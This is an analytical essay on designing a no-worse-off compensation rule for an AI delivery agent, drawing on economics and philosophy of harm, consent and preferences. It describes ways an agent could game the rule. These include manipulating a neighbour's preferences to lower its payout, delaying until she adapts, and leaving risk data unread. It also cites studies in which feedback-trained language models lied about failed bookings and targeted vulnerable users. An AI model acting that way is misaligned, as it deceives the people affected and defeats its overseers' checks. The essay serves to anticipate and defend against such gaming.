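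Paying Ana in advance protects her even better, but it does not reduce the running debt, so the agent would have to pay again later. The designer should hold advance payments in a separate deposit tied to a specific harm and period that Ana has agreed to. Otherwise the agent could label any past favour an advance. The firm must also either accept that it may pay for noise that never happens or include a refund in the agreement.

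Random checks make it harder for the agent to fit harm between inspections, but they miss a lot of harm when they are rare. Suppose there is a 1 in 30 chance of a check on any night, or about one check a month. A harm that lasts seven nights then has a (29/30)⁷, or about 79%, chance of going undetected. For the agent's expected payment to equal the harm, it would have to pay about 4.7 times the harm whenever a check caught it. This could deter the agent, but Ana would still get nothing in most cases.

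A continuous log of where the vans went and how much noise they made closes this gap. When a random check or a complaint finds one bad night, a reviewer can use the log to find and charge for all the other bad nights. Logging the vans seems better than logging Ana's sleep, since a full record of her sleep would itself harm her. The van log will show when she was exposed to noise but not how badly she slept, so someone still has to estimate her loss.

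The last protection is a floor that nobody may fall below, even temporarily. With a floor of 40, the agent in the example would reach the limit after two months without payment and would have to pay or stop before the third. A single night that took Ana to 20 would break the rule no matter how quickly the agent paid her. The rule still needs the baseline, because with only a floor the agent could comply while keeping everyone at 41. A common floor also allows larger losses for people who start higher. A neighbour who starts at 90 could lose 50 before reaching it, so the designer may also want to cap how far each person can fall below their own baseline. If illness has already brought someone down to 38, the agent should not lower them any further.

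## Sorting harms that money can make good from harms it cannot

The delivery agent can pay Ana promptly and with interest and still leave her worse off, because money cannot make up for some losses. A no-worse-off rule should forbid actions that cause such losses. But an agent that puts a price on every harm will price these losses too, pay Ana that amount, and record that she is no worse off.

### When no payment is large enough

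Full compensation is the payment c that leaves a person as well off after a harm as before it. If u is the person's utility, c solves

u(wealth + c, health after) = u(wealth, health before).

Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, define compensation for a lost possession in the same way, and treat it as infinite if no payment solves the equation. An invented utility function shows how that can happen:

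u = h(1 − exp(−w/50)).

Here w is wealth and h is health on a scale from 0 to 1. More money always helps, but each extra unit helps less, and utility can never rise above h. (These utilities are on a different scale from Ana's welfare of 50.) Suppose Ana has wealth of 100 and perfect health, so her utility is about 0.865. If her health falls to 0.9, a payment of about 62 makes up for it. If it falls to 0.6, no payment is enough, because her utility would stay below 0.6 however much money she received.

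| Ana's health after the harm | Most she would pay to avoid it | Least she would accept for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.934 | 18 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 62 |
| 0.87 | 30 | 155 |
| 0.6 | 63 | No sum is enough |

The first row matches the broken sleep for which Ana wants 30. Her price climbs steeply as the harm gets worse. When her health is at 0.87, her price is more than the 100 that the firm earns from night deliveries, and below about 0.865 no amount of money would make up for the harm.

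These results assume that money cannot buy back health. If an operation costing 150 would restore Ana's health from 0.6 to 1, a payment of 150 would be enough to compensate her. As Cook and Graham point out, compensation for a lost possession never has to exceed the price of something the owner considers equivalent. An agent therefore has to find out whether a remedy exists, and whether Ana can get it, before it decides whether money can make the harm good.

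The results also depend on the formula. If utility were h × ln(w), which has no upper limit, a fall in health to 0.9 would take a payment of about 67 to make good, close to the 62 above. But a fall to 0.6 could now be made good too, for about 2,054. It would be hard to distinguish the two formulas using records of what people accept for small harms, yet only this one puts a price on a serious injury. A designer who fits a formula to small claims and lets the agent apply it to serious injuries has therefore only assumed that money can, or cannot, make those injuries good.

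### How an agent prices a harm that has no price

The simplest way is to extend a price list. Suppose the agent has settled several claims at 62 for each loss of 0.1 in health, and now pays for larger losses in proportion. When Ana's health falls to 0.6, it pays her 248 and records full compensation. The payment raises her utility from 0.519 to 0.599, which makes up for less than a quarter of her loss.

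The agent can also value a harm by willingness to pay to avoid it, shown in the middle column of the table. Cook and Graham call this amount a ransom, and unlike compensation it is always finite. Ana would pay 63 to keep her health from falling to 0.6, so an agent that values harms this way assigns a modest figure to a loss that no sum would make good.

People may offer little to avoid a harm only because they are poor, so Lozada (2022), in *Non-monetary Valuation and the Perils of…*, prefers the term "willingness and ability to pay". For example, he argues that poor residents live in "Cancer Alley", a polluted stretch of Louisiana, because they lack wealth, not because they mind pollution less.

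Willingness to accept also depends on wealth. Suppose one of Ana's neighbours has wealth of 25 instead of 100. The neighbour's starting utility is 0.393, which is below the ceiling of 0.6, so a payment of about 28 makes up for the same injury that no payment could make up for in Ana's case. Cook and Graham cite an extreme version from the economist E. J. Mishan, who thought a destitute man might give up his life in return for money for his family. An agent that follows the formula and tries to keep its payments low would send its most dangerous vans past the poorest homes.

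The gap between the two columns may seem to show that people exaggerate their losses. Lozada quotes a textbook as saying that economic theory predicts a small difference between the two measures, but that experiments have found large ones. Some economists attribute this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. In 2004 John List studied the effect in experiments where people could trade coffee mugs for candy bars.

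Lozada replies that a gap can be rational. Suppose a person wants more in return for giving up a unit of something when they have less of it. He proves that they will then ask more for losing a given amount than they would pay to gain the same amount. The table also has a gap, although Ana's preferences are consistent. At a health of 0.9, she would accept no less than 62 but pay no more than 25.

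Real claims may still be dishonest. Ana, for example, may ask for more than her true price because she expects the agent to bargain. The agent should handle this by checking her claim, because switching to willingness to pay would also underpay people who told the truth.

### Replacing what was lost or offering something else

Even if c exists, paying it may not justify the harm. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued this in a 1989 essay, reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. He calls a payment means-replacing if it helps people pursue the same ends as before, as an artificial limb does for someone who has lost a leg. He calls it ends-displacing if it leaves them equally satisfied but pursuing different ends, as a Mediterranean cruise may leave a bereaved person "as well off but differently off".

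Many economists think this distinction makes no difference, because someone who is indifferent between two situations has no reason to complain about moving from one to the other. Goodin answers that this overlooks redistribution within one person's life. Governments should not casually take from one person's projects to benefit another person's, and he thinks it is wrong for similar reasons to force someone to give up one of their projects for another of their own.

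He offers two arguments for this. The first is that a life is better if its projects hang together over time, and forced changes break them up. Some people like variety, as he admits, so this argument can be criticized as paternalistic. The second, which seems stronger, is that respecting people's autonomy means respecting the choices they actually make, not the ones they would have made if asked. If a stranger sells Ana's house without her permission at a price she would have accepted, she still has a complaint.

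If Ana can spend the agent's 30 on windows that keep out the noise, the money replaces what she lost. If nothing she can buy will let her sleep, she can only spend it on something else, and Goodin would say the payment does not justify waking her without asking. He thinks people are comfortable with compensation at market value mainly because they can use the money to buy another of the same thing.

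For possessions, this suggests paying the cost of replacement. Cook and Graham describe a woman who inherits a diamond brooch that she could sell for $200 but replace only for $500. Its value to her probably lies between those two prices. An agent that loses the brooch and pays her the resale price has probably paid too little, while $500 would be enough even if she spent it on something else.

Goodin counts bodily integrity among the things that are largely irreplaceable, along with works of art, keepsakes and natural wonders. He objects to compulsory trades in such things, but not to voluntary ones, such as an artist's sale of a unique painting. Some people would go further and forbid the sale of, say, a person's hearing even if the person was willing. The designer of a no-worse-off rule does not have to settle that dispute to stop an agent from deafening people and then sending them money,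 though how the agent obtains consent will matter.

Goodin cites a study of financial support for ill and injured people in the United Kingdom in the late 1970s as evidence that public policy already favours replacement. Only four or perhaps five of the eighteen kinds of support paid anything for pain and suffering or lost faculties. The rest mostly replaced income or covered extra costs. This fits his view, but governments might also have avoided paying for pain because such payments are expensive and pain is hard to measure.

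He also discusses the Roskill Commission, which studied where to build a third London airport. It asked residents what price would be just high enough to compensate them for leaving their homes, and 8% said that they would not move at any price. Mishan thought a good interviewer might have got a price from some of them, though perhaps not all. Goodin argues that these residents refused because money could not replace what they would lose, such as their friends. The survey cannot show whether he is right, because the offer was imaginary and residents gave up no money by refusing it. But an agent that treated these answers as missing data and filled in the average price would ignore the people with the strongest objections.

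### Paying for a risk instead of a death

Death is the clearest case of a harm that money cannot make good. Broome (1978), in *Trying to value a life*, argues that no finite sum would compensate a person who will die immediately and cannot leave the money to anyone, because "money is no good to him when he is dead". A project that kills anyone therefore has an infinite cost if its planners measure costs by compensation, yet some such projects are clearly worthwhile.

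Mishan tried to avoid this problem by pricing the risk of death. A large project usually raises that risk slightly for many people, rather than killing anyone its planners could name in advance. Each person put at risk may accept a finite sum for the increase.

The utility function above shows how much cheaper this is. If death has a utility of 0, a person with a probability p of dying has an expected utility of (1 − p)(1 − exp(−w/50)). This is the formula for ill health with h = 1 − p, so for someone with wealth of 100, a payment of 62 makes up for a 10% risk, and no payment makes up for a risk above about 13.5%. A risk of 1 in 1,000 requires a payment of only about 0.32. The agent could therefore expose 1,000 such people to that risk for a total of about 320, even though on average one of them would die.

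Broome thinks this takes advantage of people's ignorance. In one of his examples, a sealed box contains a computer's list of the people who will die. The project passes the test if the government leaves the box shut, but fails if the government opens it. In another, the government knows the names but doesn't tell anyone. He also compares a project that will kill one known person with one that will kill a thousand unknown people, and the method ranks the second project higher.

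An agent could easily create such a case. Suppose its maintenance data would show which van's brakes are about to fail, and where. If the agent leaves the data unread, it can spread the risk over 1,000 residents at a total price of 320. If it reads the data, it finds one person whom it cannot compensate, and must stop the van. A rule that prices risks therefore gives the agent a reason not to read the data. To remove this incentive, the designer should judge the agent by what it could have learned with reasonable effort.

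People may also ignore very small risks. Broome supposes that nobody asks for payment to bear a risk of one in ten million. A country of fifty million could then kill five people at random and record no cost.

Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, adds that the compensation people need rises faster than the risk, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. But on the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, a risk is bad in proportion to its probability. In the example, one person who faces a 10% risk needs 62 in compensation, while 100 people who each face a 0.1% risk need about 32 in total, although the expected number of deaths is the same. An agent can therefore roughly halve what it pays by dividing the risk among more people.

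Broome accepts that spreading a danger may sometimes be fairer than concentrating it. But he thinks it is a coincidence if compensation sums favour the fairer option, since they have nothing to do with fairness.

He answers the original puzzle by saying that an infinite compensation sum shows that money is the wrong measure, not that a life has infinite value. Similarly, no number of roses could compensate people for most serious losses. A compensation test can show that a project is good if its planners pay, but failing the test does not show that the project is bad. When a project fails the test, planners have to weigh some people's interests against other people's.

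An agent under a no-worse-off rule cannot do this weighing. Any delivery van might kill someone, so if the rule counts the eventual death, it forbids all deliveries. If it counts only the risk beforehand, paying each resident a few coins satisfies it. It seems better for people to do the weighing by setting a ceiling on the total risk the agent may impose on anyone in a year, and for the agent to reduce the risk further where it reasonably can.

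### The case for setting a price anyway

There are good reasons to doubt anyone who says that health has no price. Many people do dangerous jobs for extra pay, and Vaupel (1981) mentions nine then-recent labour-market studies of such wage premiums. Researchers have also used surveys to ask people what they would pay to reduce a small risk of death. Vaupel reports that the resulting values of a life ranged from $50,000 to $8 million in 1978 dollars.

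These practices show that people put a price on small risks, as the formula above allows, but they don't show that this price can be multiplied up to give the price of a certain injury. The highest survey value is also 160 times the lowest, so an agent that could choose its own study would have a lot of freedom over which value to use. A worker who takes a dangerous job has at least agreed to do it, whereas Ana has not agreed to live beside a dangerous loading bay.

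Refusing to set a price also hides a decision that somebody still makes. Money for safety usually has other uses, as *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* points out, so whoever decides how to spend it puts at least an implicit dollar value on safety. Suppose better brakes would cost the firm 50,000 and reduce the chance of a death by 1 in 100. If the firm refuses to buy them, it values preventing a death at less than 5 million. It would be better to state this figure so that others can challenge it.

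A price can therefore help the firm decide how much to spend on precautions, but it is not evidence that a payment has repaired an injury. Goodin draws a similar distinction between paying £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by snipers and using that sum to decide whether to buy flak jackets.

The way courts price injuries supports the same distinction. Courts award money for pain and lost abilities, but the sums can be small. Goodin cites a study of out-of-court settlements in which the average payment for losses such as pain was £973, although nearly 40% of the cases involved permanent disability. He concludes that the main value of such awards is symbolic.

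The most serious objection is that victims may get nothing if the rule treats money as unable to help them. Money can still do some good after an injury that it cannot make up for. If Ana's health has fallen to 0.6, a payment of 100 raises her utility from 0.519 to 0.589, which is most of the gain that any sum could achieve. Goodin agrees that people should receive such payments and denies only that paying makes it acceptable to have caused the loss.

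If the agent owed nothing for harms without a price, it would also save money by causing worse harms. English law has dealt with a similar problem through awards, described by Goodin, for loss of amenities to people whose brain damage is so severe that they are unaware of what they have lost. The money cannot comfort them, but without it, the person responsible could pay less for a severe injury than for a mild one.

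Cook and Graham nevertheless think that full compensation for injury or death would be inefficient. People who could buy insurance at fair odds would arrange their money so that an extra unit was worth the same to them whether or not they were injured. In the example, Ana gets less out of money when she is in ill health, so she would rather have about 26 more when she is healthy than when her health is 0.6. She would therefore buy no insurance against the injury, although it is a disaster for her. On their view, an award that made up for the whole loss would give her more money than she would have chosen to have when injured, and would lead firms to spend too much on safety.

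This argument is a good guide to how people might insure themselves against bad luck, but it is less relevant to an agent that chooses to endanger Ana for somebody else's profit. Even if the number of injuries is efficient, the injured people are still worse off, which a no-worse-off rule is supposed to prevent. The argument does show that the amount of insurance people buy is a poor measure of how much they would lose. A church insured a Constable painting worth £100,000 for only £2,000 because, its vicar explained after a theft, the church could never replace it.

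### Three ways to write the rule

A designer can put these distinctions into a rule in several ways:

- **A single index** combines everything that matters to a person into one number, which must not fall.
- **Separate dimensions** give each person several numbers, none of which may fall.
- **Excluded harms** are listed harms for which payment never counts as repair. The rule uses an index for everything else.

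The table applies these rules after any payment. It takes money, health and sleep as the separate dimensions, and death and permanent injury as the excluded harms.

| What the agent does | Single index | Separate dimensions | Excluded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches Ana's car and pays for the repair | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wakes Ana for a month after she agrees to accept 30 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
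| Damages Ana's hearing permanently and pays the 248 on its price list | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Destroys the only photographs of Ana's mother and pays her an estimated price | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The single index is the most flexible rule and the easiest to abuse, because the agent needs only one plausible number to pass. It can also forbid trades that people want. If Ana would gladly put up with the noise in return for a piece of the firm's land to use as a garden, an index that gives gardens little weight would rule that out. An index based on reported satisfaction can also miss a harm, because Ana may adapt to deafness and report that she is as satisfied as before.

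Measuring each dimension of Ana's life separately comes closest to Goodin's view, because a gain in one dimension cannot make up for a loss in another. But this wrongly forbids almost every voluntary exchange, since people trade to give up one thing for another. Ben could not take a better-paid job if it meant losing an hour of sleep. The agent can also exploit a broad dimension. If "health" is a single number, a gym membership that makes Ana fitter could offset the damage to her hearing, just as Ben's gain can hide Ana's loss if the two neighbours share an account.

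A list of excluded harms leaves ordinary exchanges alone and protects people where the price list is most misleading. But if the list covers every risk of those harms, however small, it forbids too much, including driving a delivery van. Goodin makes a related objection to infinite values. For most pairs of goods, he says, people would give up some small amount of one for a large enough gain in the other. The list therefore needs a threshold, such as the yearly ceiling on risk, and the agent must count the combined risk of all its actions against it.

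The list will also leave things out, as the photographs show, because no designer can name everything that people would find irreplaceable. For a loss that is not on the list, the agent should have to show that Ana can buy back what she lost, or that she named a price herself before the harm. If it can show neither, it should treat the harm as excluded.

This combination seems to be the best available rule. The bonded recourse scheme for software agents already excludes some harms in this way. People should write the list and the thresholds before the agent acts, and the agent should not be able to move a harm from one category to another. If the agent causes an excluded harm, it should still pay and record the harm as unrepaired, as it would if Ana died before the money came.

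The rule costs the firm little if the noise only disturbs Ana's sleep and she has agreed to accept 30. But if the vans would damage her hearing, the firm has to find quieter vans or give up the 60 it would have kept after paying both neighbours.

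## Measuring loss when the agent can change what people want

Even when money can compensate for a harm, the right payment depends on how much Ana minds the harm. If a no-worse-off rule measures her loss by her preferences at the time of payment, the agent can owe her less by changing those preferences.

Suppose Ana at first would accept no less than 30 to put up with the noise. For a month, the agent sends her friendly messages arguing that quiet is overrated and that city people can sleep through anything. She now says she would accept 5, so the agent pays her 5, and she is no worse off by her new preferences. After paying Ben his 10, the firm keeps 85 instead of 60, so the campaign is profitable if it costs less than 25.

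Ana's price can fall without the agent evading the rule. She may have asked for 30 because she feared the vans would damage her hearing, and a reliable noise measurement may show that they won't. Or she may learn to sleep through the noise, which is different from lying awake and no longer minding. The agent's accounts show only that her price fell from 30 to 5, so they look the same in all these cases.

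The agent can lower the price by persuading Ana, by taking away her alternatives until she stops wanting them, or by waiting until she gets used to the noise.

### Talking people out of their losses

AI systems have become very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still moved participants' ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

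In another experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about donating. If Ana's change of mind faded as much as the opinions did, her price would rise from 5 to about 26. An agent trying to pay little would therefore settle with her soon after its last message.

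These experiments did not test whether an AI system can talk people out of a personal grievance. Ana may be harder to persuade than a paid volunteer discussing public policy, since the vans remind her every night of what she has lost. But the policy conversations typically lasted only 14 minutes, and a delivery agent could keep writing to her for years.

Asking Ana whether the agent had misled her would not help much. How much participants felt their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Limiting the length and speed of the agent's messages would help somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. But those debaters were still persuasive, so Ana would still face the equivalent of an expert debater.

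An agent may learn to do this without being told to manipulate people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one task, a model tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to react badly to this news, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to complain about missing it, just as Ana has little reason to claim 30 once she believes that quiet doesn't matter.

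In another task, a model learned to identify vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of users. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. The models were small by today's standards and the users were simulated, so the results do not show how often deployed systems behave this way. But they suggest that a reviewer should look at individual neighbours whose claims have fallen sharply, because those drops might not show up in an average over the whole street.

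### Wanting less because less is available

The agent can also change what Ana wants without messaging her. Suppose she hopes to move to a quiet flat at the back of her building, and the agent rents all those flats to store parcels. Once she has no way to get a quiet bedroom, she may stop wanting one.

The social theorist Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation. Elster's *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does not make him worse off. Elster objects that the fox thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. As the preface to the 2016 edition explains, Elster also argues that if preferences adapt without limit, they will be satisfied whatever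 anyone does. A no-worse-off rule based on such preferences would permit everything.

The economist Amartya Sen had a similar worry about measuring wellbeing by happiness. As the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen pointed out that people who are hungry, ill and homeless may still report being happy if they have learned to expect little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum blames such preferences on injustice, ignorance and unreflective habit. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

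Robeyns also quotes Serene Khader's definition, which treats a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and would probably not have formed in better conditions. The last condition is useful when there is no earlier preference to consult. For a child who has always lived beside the night deliveries, a reviewer can ask how much children on quiet streets would mind the noise.

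Critics consider this approach paternalistic. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, says that Sen's discussion of adaptive preferences points towards a form of paternalism that classical liberals would see as dangerous. Classical liberals would normally accept people's choices as a reasonable guide to what those people value. Robeyns thinks adaptive preferences are real but urges caution, because outsiders may mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. She recommends discussing the matter with the people concerned.

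Paternalism is a serious objection to overruling Ana about how she should live, but a much weaker one to a rule about how much the agent should pay her. If Ana would now settle for 5 but the rule gives her 30, she can enjoy the street as it is and keep the money. The rule restrains only the agent, which would otherwise profit from her change of mind. The rule would be paternalistic if it denied Ana something she now wanted, such as a night job at the loading bay, because she used to hate noise.

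### Waiting until people get used to a harm

If the agent simply delays payment, Ana may adapt on her own. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) used data that followed people over time and found that those who became disabled recovered much of their mental wellbeing. They estimated adaptation at roughly 30% to 50%, depending on the severity of the disability, but called these figures illustrative. In an earlier version, they stressed that adaptation to severe disability was incomplete and suggested ways to calculate damages for pain and suffering.

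If Ana adapted to the noise by the same proportions, her loss would fall from 30 to between 15 and 21. Interest on late payment would not protect her if the agent could also measure the loss again, because at 1% a month, a reduced debt of 15 grows to only about 19 after two years.

Legal scholars have debated how adaptation affects what injured people accept. Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2008) argue in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Settlement of Civil Lawsuits* that people who suffer a serious injury tend to expect it to make them much less happy, but within two years report being far closer to their old level of happiness than they expected, even if the injury is permanent. The sum they think would fully compensate them therefore falls while they wait for trial, so they become more willing to settle for less.

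Huang (2008), in *Emotional Adaptation and Lawsuit Settlements*, calls this use of the research facile, because people care about more than happiness and may sue for justice or revenge. Swedloff (2008), in *Accounting for Happiness in Civil Settlements*, describes the argument as applying to "adaptable" injuries, those that do not permanently affect a person's happiness.

Even if Bronsteen and colleagues are right about what victims will accept, victims aren't necessarily owed less. One argument for reducing damages is that people who overestimate their future suffering would otherwise receive more than they lose. But a cheerful person who can no longer walk has still lost the ability to walk, and might give a great deal to get it back. Reducing the payment would also let the person who caused the injury benefit from the victim's efforts to cope. This objection to reducing the payment seems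 decisive when an agent chose to cause the harm and can delay the claim. Still, the research is a reason to treat Ana's first estimate with some caution, since she may be wrong about how much the noise will bother her.

### Whose preferences an agent should serve

The same problem arises in designing AI systems to satisfy people's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person as having a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's actions can change both the world and θ, and a person may judge the same event differently in different states. The designer must therefore decide which states' judgments count.

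In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. The user rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as they come in, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onwards. The system therefore converts him, although he did not want this at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose the preferences that count, and found a problem with each.

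| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gives people preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | The system may manipulate people as long as they approve afterwards |
| Those the person has at the start | The system may stop people from changing their minds, or lead them into a life they come to dislike |
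| Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people develop better preferences, and may still influence them badly |
| Those at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | The system may still use tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to make a contestable moral choice, and the system may still move people away from that set |
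| Every set the person could come to have | Often the system may only do nothing |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the problem with starting preferences. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his starting preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

The last row of the table is closely related to a no-worse-off rule. Carroll and colleagues call a plan unambiguously desirable if

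EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the plan's expected value as judged in state θ. This protects all of one person's possible selves, much as an ordinary no-worse-off rule protects different people. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing passes, because the user's original self objects to any exposure.

Compensation makes the condition easier to meet in Ana's case. She would need 30 under her original preferences and 5 after being persuaded, so a payment of 30 is enough for both. But the condition covers every state she could reach. If the agent could make her so afraid of vans that she would want 500, the condition would require paying her 500 even if the agent never frightened her. A practical rule should therefore count only the preferences she actually has before and after the act, and perhaps those she would have had without the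 agent.

### Taking away the reason to interfere

Another approach is to make the agent ignore any benefit it would get from changing people's preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats preferences as "delicate", meaning that what they should be is hard to specify and manipulating them can easily do damage. The agent judges each action as if people's preferences were what they would have been under some default action.

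Suppose that by default the agent sends Ana no messages and her price stays at 30. If a campaign costs 8 and lowers her price to 5, an ordinary agent gains 17 by running it. An agent with the new objective still counts her loss as 30, so it expects to lose 8 and has no reason to run the campaign.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. An agent with the new objective takes the long path and earns 1. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path, even if it accidentally pushed them in.

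Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. In Ana's case, it would create the same loophole as a per-step check, because an agent that changed her mind by accident last month could pay her less this month. The designer should therefore have the agent keep using her original preferences as the reference for all its later decisions.

The new objective removes the agent's reason to change preferences, but the agent may still change them as a side effect. In a simulated recommendation system, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The objective slowed this drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Ana's preference for quiet may well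 not be stable in this sense, because the noise of night deliveries can make her expect less quiet. The rule must therefore also specify how much she is owed once her preferences have changed.

### Comparing four yardsticks

A good rule should protect Ana without forbidding education, which also changes what people want. Suppose a tutoring agent offers Ben a year of piano lessons. He now values his free evenings at 20 and being able to play at 5, so the lessons would leave him 15 worse off. After a year, he would value playing at 60 and his evenings still at 20, so he would be 40 better off. Without the lessons, he would never come to care about the piano.

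| Preferences used to measure the loss | What the agent owes Ana | Ben's piano lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Those before the act | 30 | Fail, with a loss of 15 |
| Those after the act | 5 | Pass, with a gain of 40 |
| Both, so that neither shows a loss | 30 | Fail |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | 30, unless her preferences would have changed anyway | Fail, with a loss of 15 |

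Only one of these four yardsticks counts Ben's lessons as acceptable, and it also lets the agent underpay Ana, so none of them gives the right answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their conspiracy example, where the influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays exactly the same.

The two cases differ in ways the table leaves out. Ben may want the lessons because he hopes to care more about music, whereas Ana never asked the agent to make her care less about quiet. The model used by Carroll and colleagues cannot directly express a wish about one's own future preferences. Changing Ben's tastes also doesn't reduce anything the tutor owes him.

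One advantage of using the preferences Ana would have had without the agent, instead of her earlier ones, is that they reflect changes in her life. Her loss from the noise may be only 5 if she starts working nights elsewhere, or 45 if she has a baby. But nobody can observe those preferences, so the agent could claim that she would have stopped minding the noise anyway.

The best rule seems to combine several of these yardsticks:

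- The agent starts from the preferences Ana had before it first dealt with her. If no such record exists, it uses those of similar people whom it has not affected.
- If she loses more by her later preferences, the agent pays the higher amount.
- If she loses less, the agent may pay less only when she asked for the change beforehand, or when someone independent confirms that it had a cause outside the agent's control. Correcting a factual mistake also counts, if the evidence comes from someone who doesn't gain from a lower payment.

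Under this rule, Ben can have his piano lessons if he asks for them knowing they may change his tastes. Ana gets 30 after the campaign, and she also gets 30 if she adapts while the agent delays payment.

The rule will sometimes make the firm pay too much. If Ana really does stop minding the noise, the firm still pays 30 for a loss that is now 5. Over many years, overpaying could close a service that no longer bothers anyone. The firm could avoid this by asking her to agree a new price for future nights after the agent has gone some time without contacting her about the noise. Judging by how quickly opinions recovered in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a gap of about a year might remove most of the effect of persuasion. Ana might still have adapted to bad sleep, so a lower price should also require evidence that she is sleeping better, not just complaining less.

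## Deciding when consent must come before the harm

Suppose the agent runs the night deliveries for a month without asking anyone, then promptly gives Ana a payment worth 30 to her by the preferences she had at the start, which brings her back to 50. If she has lost nothing overall, what was wrong with not asking her?

Under the separate tests for permission and repair, Ana's agreement counts as a reason to wake her, but the agent's plan to pay her does not. This distinction needs defending because asking takes time and money, and some worthwhile things would never happen if everyone had to agree first.

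### A broken arm and a gift of gold

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin discussed an extreme version of the problem in 1999. A rich man wants to give some of his wealth to the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He cannot visit or communicate with them, so he drops cubes of gold from a plane. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold, which leaves him far better off than before.

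A no-worse-off rule that looks only at overall welfare would permit what the rich man did to the islander. Shiffrin thinks he wronged the islander, and her explanation depends on the purpose of the injury. On her view, a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his life, because the injury spares him something worse, but nobody may break his arm to improve his memory without his consent. She calls a good like the improved memory, which neither removes nor prevents a harm, a pure benefit. She concludes that even a large pure benefit does not justify seriously harming someone who has not consented.

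On a comparative account of harm, such as Richens and colleagues' definition, the islander seems unharmed, because he is better off than if the gold had never fallen. Shiffrin instead treats harm as a condition, such as pain or disability, that puts people's lives or experiences in conflict with their will. A broken arm is such a condition even when gold comes with it.

Defenders of the comparative account can reply that the cube harmed the man in one respect and benefited him in another. They can also compare what happened with a case in which the cube landed at his feet. He would then have had both the gold and a sound arm, so the impact did leave him worse off. Richens and colleagues' causal method similarly separates the effect of the noise from that of the payment. Defenders can also say that the man was not harmed overall, but that the rich man had no right to take that risk with somebody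 else's body. A designer need not choose between these accounts, because each captures something that a comparison of final welfare misses.

If Ana is comfortably off, her 30 is a pure benefit, and on Shiffrin's view it could not justify a serious harm. The answer is less clear if Ana is behind on her rent and the 30 would prevent an eviction. An agent could then treat its neighbours' poverty as permission to disturb them. But the agent, unlike the rich man, can ask Ana whether she wants the money on those terms.

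### Fear and the division of the gains

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks why people should not be free to cross one another's boundaries, for instance by injuring someone or taking their property, as long as they pay full compensation. His "full compensation" is roughly what a no-worse-off rule requires.

One of his answers is that such a system would frighten people. If anyone may break your arm as long as they compensate you fairly, you have reason to be afraid even if nobody ever does it. An attacker can pay the victim for the injury and for the fear that came before it, but nobody pays the people who were afraid but were never attacked. Suppose 200 other households know that the agent may wake any street it likes, and each loses 0.5 by worrying about it. Together they lose 100, as much as the firm's whole gain, and nobody counts that loss. If the agent had to ask first,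 they could stop worrying, knowing they could refuse.

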